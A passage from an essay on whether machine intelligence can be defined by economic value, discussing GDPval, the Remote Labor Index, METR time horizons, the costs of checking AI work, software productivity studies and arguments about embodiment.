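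| Grace and colleagues, second question | Every occupation | Human workers | Yes | No |

### Ability and market conditions

If a definition of machine intelligence includes cost, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on prices. Suppose a system translates contracts as well as a professional and costs $40 an hour to run. It is cheaper than a translator in Zurich who charges $90 but more expensive than one in Cairo who charges $15, so it meets the standard only in Zurich. If cheaper electricity cut its running cost to $10 an hour, it would meet the standard in both cities without any change to the system.

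Definitions that mention only the value of work have a similar problem. A care assistant earns a wage for washing and dressing an old man, and on Sundays his daughter does the same without pay. The work takes the same abilities, but a count of wages includes only the care assistant's share. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that nobody could fully test a machine against the charter's definition, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. Aguilera Briones asks who sets the standard. A company that profits from a particular verdict is not an independent judge, and a declaration that AGI has arrived can affect investment, regulation and contracts.

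The argument for these definitions is that they measure what society cares about. A government planning for unemployment needs to know which work machines can do and whether they would do it for less than the current wage, and a reasoning score is of little use for this. It is also harder for test designers to choose tasks that happen to suit a machine, because customers and employers decide what counts as paid work.

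This is a good defence of using paid work to predict the effects of AI, but it doesn't make wages a measure of intelligence, and one definition doesn't need to cover both. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society into three stages. The Zurich translator would learn more from hearing that a system matches her work, costs $40 an hour and has few users so far than from hearing whether it is AGI.

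### The person who already has the job

An employer who is thinking of buying a machine compares it with the current worker, who was selected and trained for the job, rather than with an average adult. The machine's rank among the general population can therefore be almost irrelevant.

Suppose an occupation draws its workers evenly from the top 5% of the population at its main skill. Half of the workers are then in the top 2.5%, so the median worker stands at the 97.5th percentile. If the skill follows a bell curve, she is nearly two standard deviations above the average adult. The share of these workers that a machine outperforms depends on its percentile among all adults:

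| Machine's percentile among all adults | Share of the workers it outperforms |
|---|---|
| 50th | 0% |
| 95th | 0% |
| 96th | 20% |
| 97.5th | 50% |
| 99th | 80% |

Real selection is less strict than this, so a machine at the population median would compete with a very small number of the workers. It could still rise from the 50th percentile to the 95th with hardly any effect on the occupation, and then pass nearly everyone in it over the last five points. Someone who watched only employment figures might conclude that the machine had made no progress for years and then suddenly improved.

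For many jobs, employers select only weakly for reasoning. A care home wants someone who is punctual, patient with confused residents, able to lift and willing to work nights. Suppose it hires from the top 5% in overall suitability, which has a correlation of only 0.2 with reasoning. If both follow bell curves, the median worker is at about the 66th percentile in reasoning, and a machine at the population median would reason better than about a third of the staff. That wouldn't let it replace a third of them, because the weak correlation also means that reasoning contributes little to being good at the job.

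### GDPval

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared models with people who had done well in their jobs. Their test, built at OpenAI, covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o to classify the tasks.

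This selection produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each occupation, and the main comparison uses a public set of 220, five from each. Wages therefore affected which occupations were included, but high-paid and low-paid occupations have equal weight in the score.

The professionals who wrote the tasks, and whose own work the models had to match, needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition and promotion. On average, they had 14 years' experience. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, so they were probably better than the median worker in their occupations. A typical task is a request with files attached. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment firm must prepare a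 quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices, while following certain World Health Organization standards.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the results. They read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The researchers produced three answers per task from each model and had three graders assess each answer. The blinding was imperfect because graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

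In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This was fairly close to equality, since two equally good professionals would each win or tie in a little over half the comparisons, with ties counting for both. When other experts reviewed a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

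By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a combined win and tie rate of 74% against experienced professionals (60% wins and 14% ties), so it won more than twice as often as it lost.

Most figures for newer models come from a different test, GDPval-AA, which the firm Artificial Analysis adapted from the public tasks. It ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a match. In the version Brand and Burnham describe, an AI model judges the work, and models are compared only with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for Opus 5 in the summer of 2026, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so graders would be expected to prefer Astra's work about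 44% of the time. Astra took far fewer steps per task, 24 against Sol's 45, and may have stopped too soon.

Astra's drop is a warning against inferring ability at work from reasoning scores, because the same model had made an enormous advance on ARC-AGI-3. But the Elo rating doesn't update the 74% figure, because it can't be converted into a win rate against professionals unless professionals have a rating too.

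GDPval also leaves out some of the thinking a job requires, because the request normally specifies what to produce and supplies whatever the worker needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tried shorter requests, on average 42% of the original length, which left out details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and had particular trouble working out the context. Employees often get similarly incomplete requests from their managers, but they can ask for clarification.

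### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole projects rather than single office tasks. Their organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The freelancers had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours through the site. The researchers checked 550 projects, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240.

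Each project has a written brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music, data analysis and web games. They took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, and their average price was about $633. Clients had already bought most of this work, so the index is more closely tied to the market than tasks written for a test. This also means that the human examples are successes, because a freelancer is unlikely to submit a failed project and the reviewers would probably have rejected it.

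Three evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. To pass, it had to satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment, much less than GDPval's graders, and agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all projects failed, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did recheck every piece of AI work that had passed.

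Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself), had the highest automation rate in the first results, at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is about half its rate by number of projects.

A non-expert could have spotted many of the failures. One video was eight seconds long instead of eight minutes, and in some architectural projects a house looked different from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's work, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupted files in 17.6%. The successes were mostly sound effects and other audio work, logos and advertisements, written reports, and charts that could be made with code alone.

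The scores have since risen very quickly:

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports the latest ranking, from 10 November, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety said the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But a score above 40% can double at most once more, and the remaining projects may be the hardest.

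Some of the rise also comes from giving models more time, software, money and feedback. According to Brand and Burnham, models in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a spending limit of $30. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a model could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. Fable 5 could spend up to $150. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

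The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better tools. The further rise to 41.3% is harder to attribute to tools, since the models in November also had up to 24 hours. However, there is no human figure to compare with the 41.3%. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first, but it isn't clear how often.

### Why the two figures differ

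In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests used experts' judgments and counted a tie with the human as a success. They sample very different work, so the two scores don't contradict each other.

The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains the difference in results. GDPval's tasks take people about seven hours and the index's projects about 29, and within GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on the index's long projects as on its short ones. A model may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, but take only minutes on a coding project that would take a person hours. The human times are also rough estimates. The median for GDPval's public tasks was five hours in the original paper,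 but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours, based on later estimates by Snorkel AI.

A third test makes task length look even less important. APEX-Agents, made by the company Mercor, consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. These tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, yet the top score in February was only 30%. However, Mercor had deliberately made them harder for models and had mixed the useful files with irrelevant ones, as is common in offices.

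Poor tools explain less of the gap than one might expect. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% on the index with improved software and a much longer time limit. Stricter grading of the same kind of work does not explain the gap either. Much of the GPT-5 work that lost on GDPval was still usable, so grading only on whether a client could accept the work would probably have raised its score there.

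The type of work seems to matter most. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks that typically produce a document or spreadsheet. The index includes more work that an evaluator can look at or listen to, often in several files that have to be consistent. For example, an architect's floor plan, 3D model and pictures must all show the same bathroom, and a mistake in any one of them can spoil the whole project.

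Checking this kind of work also takes skills that the models lacked. In one bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who opened only the picture would have missed the flaws. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is some reason to trust GDPval-AA's ranking, but not the size of the gaps between models.

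The market price of work explains very little about how well AI models do it. Based on average times and costs, the professionals' time on GDPval was worth about $54 an hour, while the freelancers in the index earned about $22. Models did far better on the higher-paid work. The comparison is loose because some freelancers may live where wages are low, and GDPval's figure uses typical US wages rather than actual fees. But wages depend on how many people can do the work and how much others want it done, and neither has much to do with how hard the work is for a machine.

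Whether AI meets a definition like the charter's therefore depends on which work is sampled. GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed professionals on 60% of GDPval's comparisons, which counts as "most", but Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat freelancers on only 41.3% of the index's projects. Averaging the two results would not help, because neither set of work represents the whole economy. *Joules-to-GDP* describes 83 new tasks, with a median of six files each instead of one, that would extend GDPval from 44 occupations to 80. These tasks still don't represent occupations in proportion to their share of GDP.

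Both tests leave out physical work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The index also leaves out tutoring, because it requires a client, and project management, because it requires a team. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, with people doing less work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating and checking it.

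## Why strong reasoning can add little output

A model that could do most of an office's keyboard work might still add little to its output, because people have to plan the work, hand it over and check it. Even when a task involves no physical work, a correct answer may add little value.

### Small errors in long work

Suppose an accounts office asks a model to prepare the month's payments, which takes a hundred steps, such as reading an invoice, finding the matching order and comparing the prices. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole batch is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clerk with the same error rate would do no better if she couldn't check and correct her work.

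A person can go back and correct mistakes, and so can a model with suitable tools. If the model notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors as it works, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance of a batch with no errors then rises to about 90%, even though the model is no more likely to get a step right the first time.

Errors often aren't independent, either. Suppose one batch in ten contains ten invoices in a format the model always misreads, each causing an error in one step, and the model makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of steps right overall, but nine batches in ten have no errors. An office that could recognise the difficult batches would give them to a clerk and leave the rest to the model.

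Real models fall in between. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two time horizons for one model

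*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete with 50% reliability. The 80% horizon is the same measure at 80% reliability. Both refer to the expert's working time, which is usually much longer than the model's.

METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives each model several attempts at every task, and fits a curve to the results:

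p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability of success on a task that an expert completes in time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR (2026) estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Its 80% horizon is only a little over one hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The model therefore has an even chance of completing tasks that would take an expert one and a half working days, but someone who wants an 80% success rate has to limit it to tasks that would take an expert about an hour.

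These figures are less certain than they look. METR has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also fits easy and hard tasks with a single curve that has only two parameters. When it recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change could only add successes.

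METR's tasks can no longer reliably measure newer models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Even with an exact horizon, a firm wouldn't know how much work it could hand over. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite standard of success, and models do worse on messier ones. METR (2026) also notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to detect. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 98% gives a horizon of about a minute, but this mostly reflects the shape of the curve. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range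 of lengths, so nobody yet knows how long a task the best models can complete that reliably.

### The cost of checking

A firm doesn't always need 98%. The success rate it needs depends largely on how cheaply someone can tell a good result from a bad one. Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of a machine's attempt, c the cost of checking the attempt, and p the probability that it is good. If the firm tries the machine first and has a person do the task whenever the attempt fails, it pays a and c every time, and H in the share 1 − p of cases where the machine fails. The expected cost is

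a + c + (1 − p)H,

which is less than H when

p > (a + c)/H.

With H = 100, a = 2 and c = 20, trying the machine first pays if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. A machine that succeeded half the time would bring the average cost down from 100 to 72, though few employers would keep a person who failed at half of her tasks. The threshold rises quickly with the cost of checking:

| Cost of checking | Success rate needed |
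|---|---|
| 5 | 7% |
| 20 | 22% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 102%, so it never pays |

A system that is worse than people at a task can still be useful if its work is quick to check. A programmer may need a day to find a bug but only a minute to run the tests that show whether a fix works. A model that finds the bug one time in three is therefore worth trying first, even if the programmer would nearly always find it eventually.

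A system can be better than people and still not increase their output. If a lawyer still has to read every clause of a contract herself, a model that catches things she missed won't let her handle more contracts.

The lawyer could stop checking the model's work if it makes fewer mistakes than she does, but the severity of the mistakes also matters. Suppose her review costs 100, and 5% of her reviews contain a mistake that costs the client 1,000. The expected total is 150 per review. The model's review costs 2, and 3% of its reviews contain a mistake. If its mistakes are like hers, the expected total is only 32. If it sometimes misses things no lawyer would miss, and its mistakes cost 10,000 each, the total is 302. She would have to see the model's work on a great many contracts to learn which figure is closer, and she might be liable for its mistakes either way.

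The rule also assumes that the check catches every failure and that checking doesn't get harder as models improve. A program that doesn't run is quick to reject, but one that runs with a single hidden fault can take hours to check. METR similarly argues that a model with twice the time horizon may need human help half as often but will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes more work.

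For much office work, though, checking seems quick enough to be worthwhile. GDPval's graders needed a little over an hour to compare pieces of work that took people about seven hours to produce, which suggests a threshold of around 15%, far below the models' scores. An employer has no professional's version to compare with, so the real threshold is probably higher. Even so, the time needed to check one piece of work is unlikely to be the whole reason that strong models add so little output.

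### When the rest of the process stays slow

Suppose a software team needs 100 days to produce a new version of its program, and spends 30 of them writing code. A model makes coding ten times faster, so those 30 days become three. The team still needs the other 70 days to decide what to build, review the code, test it and talk to customers. The new version now takes 73 days, so the team works about 1.37 times as fast.

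In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the new time is (1 − s) + s/k of the old, and the speed-up is

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − s):

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
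| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

A team that gets its code instantly gains no more than a team whose AI does 60% of the work at twice human speed. If a model that already writes good code becomes excellent at it, k rises but the team gains little. Making the model passable at reviewing or testing would help much more, because s would rise. This is one reason a large improvement on a difficult reasoning test can have almost no effect on output.

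The formula can also overestimate the speed-up, because it assumes that the other 70 days of work stay the same. If the extra code made that work take 10% longer, the total would be 80 days and the speed-up would fall to 1.25.

### From writing code to releasing software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for bottlenecks in the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. They matched each developer who had started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing them with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, since some of those developers might have been using AI privately.

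The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, a second kind of tool edits files while the programmer watches, and a third works alone on a whole assignment. For developers who used all three, commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions of a program, by only 30%. The first two generations show a similar decline between the first stage and the last, measured 21 to 30 weeks after a developer took up the tool:

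| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues normally review before it joins the main program.

The headline drop from 180% to 30% is a little exaggerated. Agents that work alone can't issue releases, so they add to the study's count of commits but not to its count of releases. Without these agents, the drop is from 140% to 30%, which is still very large. Lines of code are also a poor measure of work done, because AI tends to write longer code than people do.

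Demirer and colleagues also tested whether developers adopt new tools just before busy periods. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made about 23% more commits in the long run. The increase was 109% for agents working alongside a developer, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

To measure how tight the bottlenecks are, Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between the code coming into a stage and the human effort there, which describes how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Their estimate was 0.25, and anything below 1 means that the two mostly need each other. If a stage leans on incoming code with a weight θ, an unlimited supply of code multiplies its output by

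(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where σ is the elasticity. With σ = 0.5 this is the limit in Amdahl's law, so a weight of 0.3 gives 1.43. With σ = 0.25 the same weight gives only 1.13. On this estimate, piling up code in front of a reviewer helps even less than the simple formula suggests.

However, the study infers the human bottleneck from the shrinking effects, and the pattern would look much the same if a lot of the extra code wasn't worth releasing. Figures from four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, are consistent with both explanations. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

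### A company that doubled its pull requests

Reviewers' workload is easier to see in a single company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer that passed review and were merged into the main program. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

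The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, but not all of the increase was due to AI. He et al. compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption, and neither was statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use.

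The target put great pressure on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The company kept up mainly by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
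| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as a program that nobody at the company fully understands any more. In the checking rule, the company lowered c. The saving is real if the AI reviewers catch most of the faults that people used to catch. Otherwise, the company has only put off the work of dealing with those faults.

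Programmers disagree about whether people should review AI-written code. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one side sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, while the other wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

He and his colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Pull requests are also only an intermediate product. In the GitHub study, they rose much more than releases did, so a company that doubles its pull requests may be giving its customers far less than twice as much useful software.

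### Learning on the job

Much of the work that AI hasn't sped up depends on things people learn on the job, such as which customer always changes his mind or why a strange piece of code has to stay. In a 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of learning is what models most lack. In his view, raw intelligence matters less to people's usefulness at work than their ability to learn how their workplace runs, work out what went wrong last time and improve a little with practice.

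Patel argued that a model doesn't improve in this way. It may pick up a user's preferences during a long conversation, but it loses them when the conversation ends, and the user can only try to write better instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong, so that no pupil gets to practise even as the notes improve.

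A model that starts out better than a new employee can still be the worse choice if the employee improves and the model doesn't. Suppose a new clerk makes 40 mistakes in her first month and 25% fewer each month than the month before, while a model makes ten every month. From her sixth month onwards, the clerk makes fewer mistakes than the model. She makes about 155 in the first year to the model's 120, but about 160 over two years to its 240. A test in the first week would miss her improvement and find only that the model made a quarter as many mistakes.

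METR's time horizons have the same limitation. Its tasks are self-contained, and METR compares the times humans take on them to those of a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project. Someone who had worked on the project for years might do equivalent work much faster.

By late 2026, part of Patel's argument was out of date. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but systems can now keep notes and use them later. The programming tool Claude Code, for example, reads a file of project instructions at the start of each conversation, and GPT-6 Astra can condense the record of a long game and continue from the summary. An office with such a system can correct a mistake once and expect the correction to apply the next day.

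Like the notes in Patel's saxophone lesson, these features still hold only what a person or the model has put into words. An experienced clerk may sense that an invoice looks wrong before she can explain why. A model with good notes may make up for lacking that sense, since it can read far more notes than a person could. Testing this would require placing a model and a new clerk in the same office for a year and comparing how much each improved.

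At the software company, adopting AI raised a developer's number of pull requests by about 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the rise was about 12% and may have been due to chance. This fits Patel's view, because old code reflects many decisions that nobody wrote down. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

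The two software studies support different explanations for why gains grow over time. At He and colleagues' company, the effect of adopting AI rose from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine, and they link the growth to developers' accumulated use of the tools. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release. The effect on these developers' commits declined and levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model had improved more than its users had.

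Neither result is conclusive. When He and colleagues tested for the effect of new models, a made-up release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. Neither study tested whether a model itself got better at a particular job by doing it.

### Missing abilities or slow adoption

Patel attributes AI's modest effects to abilities that models lack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on slow adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI methods can improve quickly while people, companies and laws take much longer to adjust. They give the example of factory electrification, where owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after factories had changed their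 layout and ways of working.

Patel replied in a later essay that slow adoption is mostly an excuse for models' missing abilities. He argued that firms would adopt a model faster than they hire people if it were like a human worker, because it could read all of a company's documents within minutes and every copy would have the skills of the best one. Firms already hire strangers, even though doing so is slow and risky.

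He also pointed to AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and employers would pay enormous sums for a machine that could replace them. The largest AI companies each take in tens of billions a year, well under 1% of that. This is good evidence that models can't yet fully replace these workers, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept.

Revenue is a poor measure of what AI adds to output, because a product can sell for far less than it is worth. Pocket calculators took over a lot of paid arithmetic, but competition between manufacturers kept them cheap. Revenue can also grow much faster than output. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twentyfold. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so the AI supplier's income per pull request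 rose more than tenfold.

This spending may still have been sensible. For a developer who costs $12,000 a month, tools that cost $856 pay for themselves if they make the developer's work worth about 7% more. Rising revenue is compatible with either explanation. It shows that customers expect a benefit, but that benefit may be much smaller than the headlines about revenue suggest.

The simplest version of the adoption argument, that people aren't yet using AI, fails at least for programming. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, which He and colleagues cite, over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. If adoption is still the problem, it must be because their organisations haven't adapted enough to the tools. Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI don't measure this kind of change either, since they count a firm whose staff use it to polish emails the same as one that has rebuilt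 its work around it.

AI has been widely used before with only small gains in output. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American developers published. Yet the productivity gain by the end of 2024 was only 3.6%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, and it came entirely from experienced programmers. The tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the size of the gain is out of date, but it shows that surveys of usage reveal little about output.

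The company with the doubling target offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor. It had willing managers and unlimited access to the tools, but it needed ten months and a new review system to come close to its target. Ten months is still much shorter than the decades factories took. The sharp rise after Opus 4.5 supports Patel, because the developers already had the tool and gained more from it once the model improved.

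The two explanations can also be true together. In the bottleneck formula, missing abilities limit the share of the work that AI can speed up, and slow reorganisation keeps the remaining work as slow as before. A large firm could try to separate their effects by leaving half its teams on one model for a year, giving the other half every new release, and counting the software from each half that customers use. Slow reorganisation would be the better explanation if the teams with the old model kept improving at nearly the same rate as the others, while improvement only in the teams with new models would point to missing abilities.

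## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Some people think models lack abilities that matter at work because they have never had a body. But "intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things:

- A body is part of what intelligence is, as three sides are part of what a triangle is.
- A mind needs a body to acquire intelligence, as a founder needs a mould to cast a bell, although the finished bell rings without the mould.
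- Bodily action is one of the abilities that an intelligence must have to count as *general*, along with reasoning and memory.

Suppose an illness took away all the care assistant's feeling and movement but left her brain unharmed. If the first claim is true, she would lose some or all of her intelligence. If only the second is true, she would lose none, because she has already acquired it. If only the third is true, she would reason as well as before but be less general.

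Evidence for one claim may not bear on the others. A baby learns what "heavy" means by picking things up, which supports the second claim, at least for babies. It doesn't support the first, because an adult can think about weight without lifting anything. A machine that can't make a bed lacks an ability that the third claim requires, but it may still reason well.

### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1990 and 1991 that engineers should build intelligence up from perception and action. Most AI programs of the time reasoned about descriptions of the world that people had written. Given a description of a room containing a hungry man, a chair and some bananas out of reach, for example, a program might work out that the man should stand on the chair. Brooks thought the person who wrote such a description had already done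 the hard part by choosing to include the chair and leave out the wallpaper.

Brooks also appealed to evolution. Life has existed for about 3.5 billion years and writing for only about 5,000. Nearly all of that time went into evolving creatures that could move around, sense their surroundings and stay alive, so he inferred that these abilities were the difficult ones and that reasoning would be fairly simple once they were in place.

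One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. Separate mechanisms controlled its wheels, arm and hand, each reacting to its own sensors without a central plan. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could give Herbert a can and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Herbert didn't need a stored description of the office because it could keep checking its surroundings.

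Herbert showed that a machine can do something useful in a messy place with very little reasoning, but not that reasoning has to grow out of such behaviour. The argument from evolution is also weak, because the time natural selection took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Language models have since reached research mathematics without first learning to act in the physical world, which is strong evidence against the view that every intelligent machine must start with perception and movement. But they learned from text by people who had spent their lives seeing and handling things. The second claim could therefore still be true in a weaker form, in which a machine doesn't need a body itself but has to learn from people who have one.

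### Harnad's dictionary

A machine that learns only from other people's words may not know what the words are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated this in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) with a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only more characters. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult but perhaps possible, since people decipher ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary, even with everything ever written in Chinese.

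His solution was to connect some words to the senses. A child who has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and may recognise the first zebra she sees. Only a basic set of words needs a direct connection, because descriptions can connect the others to the senses indirectly.

Harnad also wanted a harder test than Turing's typed one. His "Total Turing Test" adds robotic abilities, such as telling objects apart, identifying them and handling them, so a machine would have to help a man out of a bath as well as explain how to do it.

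Harnad's argument applies less clearly to current models than to the programs he was criticising, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He suggested neural networks as a way to connect names with sensory input. Current models are neural networks, and one that learns from captioned photographs does roughly what he proposed for sight, which requires a source of images but not limbs.

He may also have underestimated how much a learner can get from text. Written descriptions place orange between red and yellow, and purple between red and blue. Someone who knew all these relations but had never seen a colour would be like a visitor who has a perfect street map but doesn't know where she is. Two street signs would let her use the whole map. Similarly, a little experience might ground many words.

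In a footnote, Harnad says that grounding is a problem for explaining human minds, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols could produce all the intelligent performance engineers wanted, he sees no reason to demand that the symbols also mean something to the machine. Someone who defines general intelligence by performance could therefore accept his whole argument and still call an ungrounded model generally intelligent.

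### Thinking without senses

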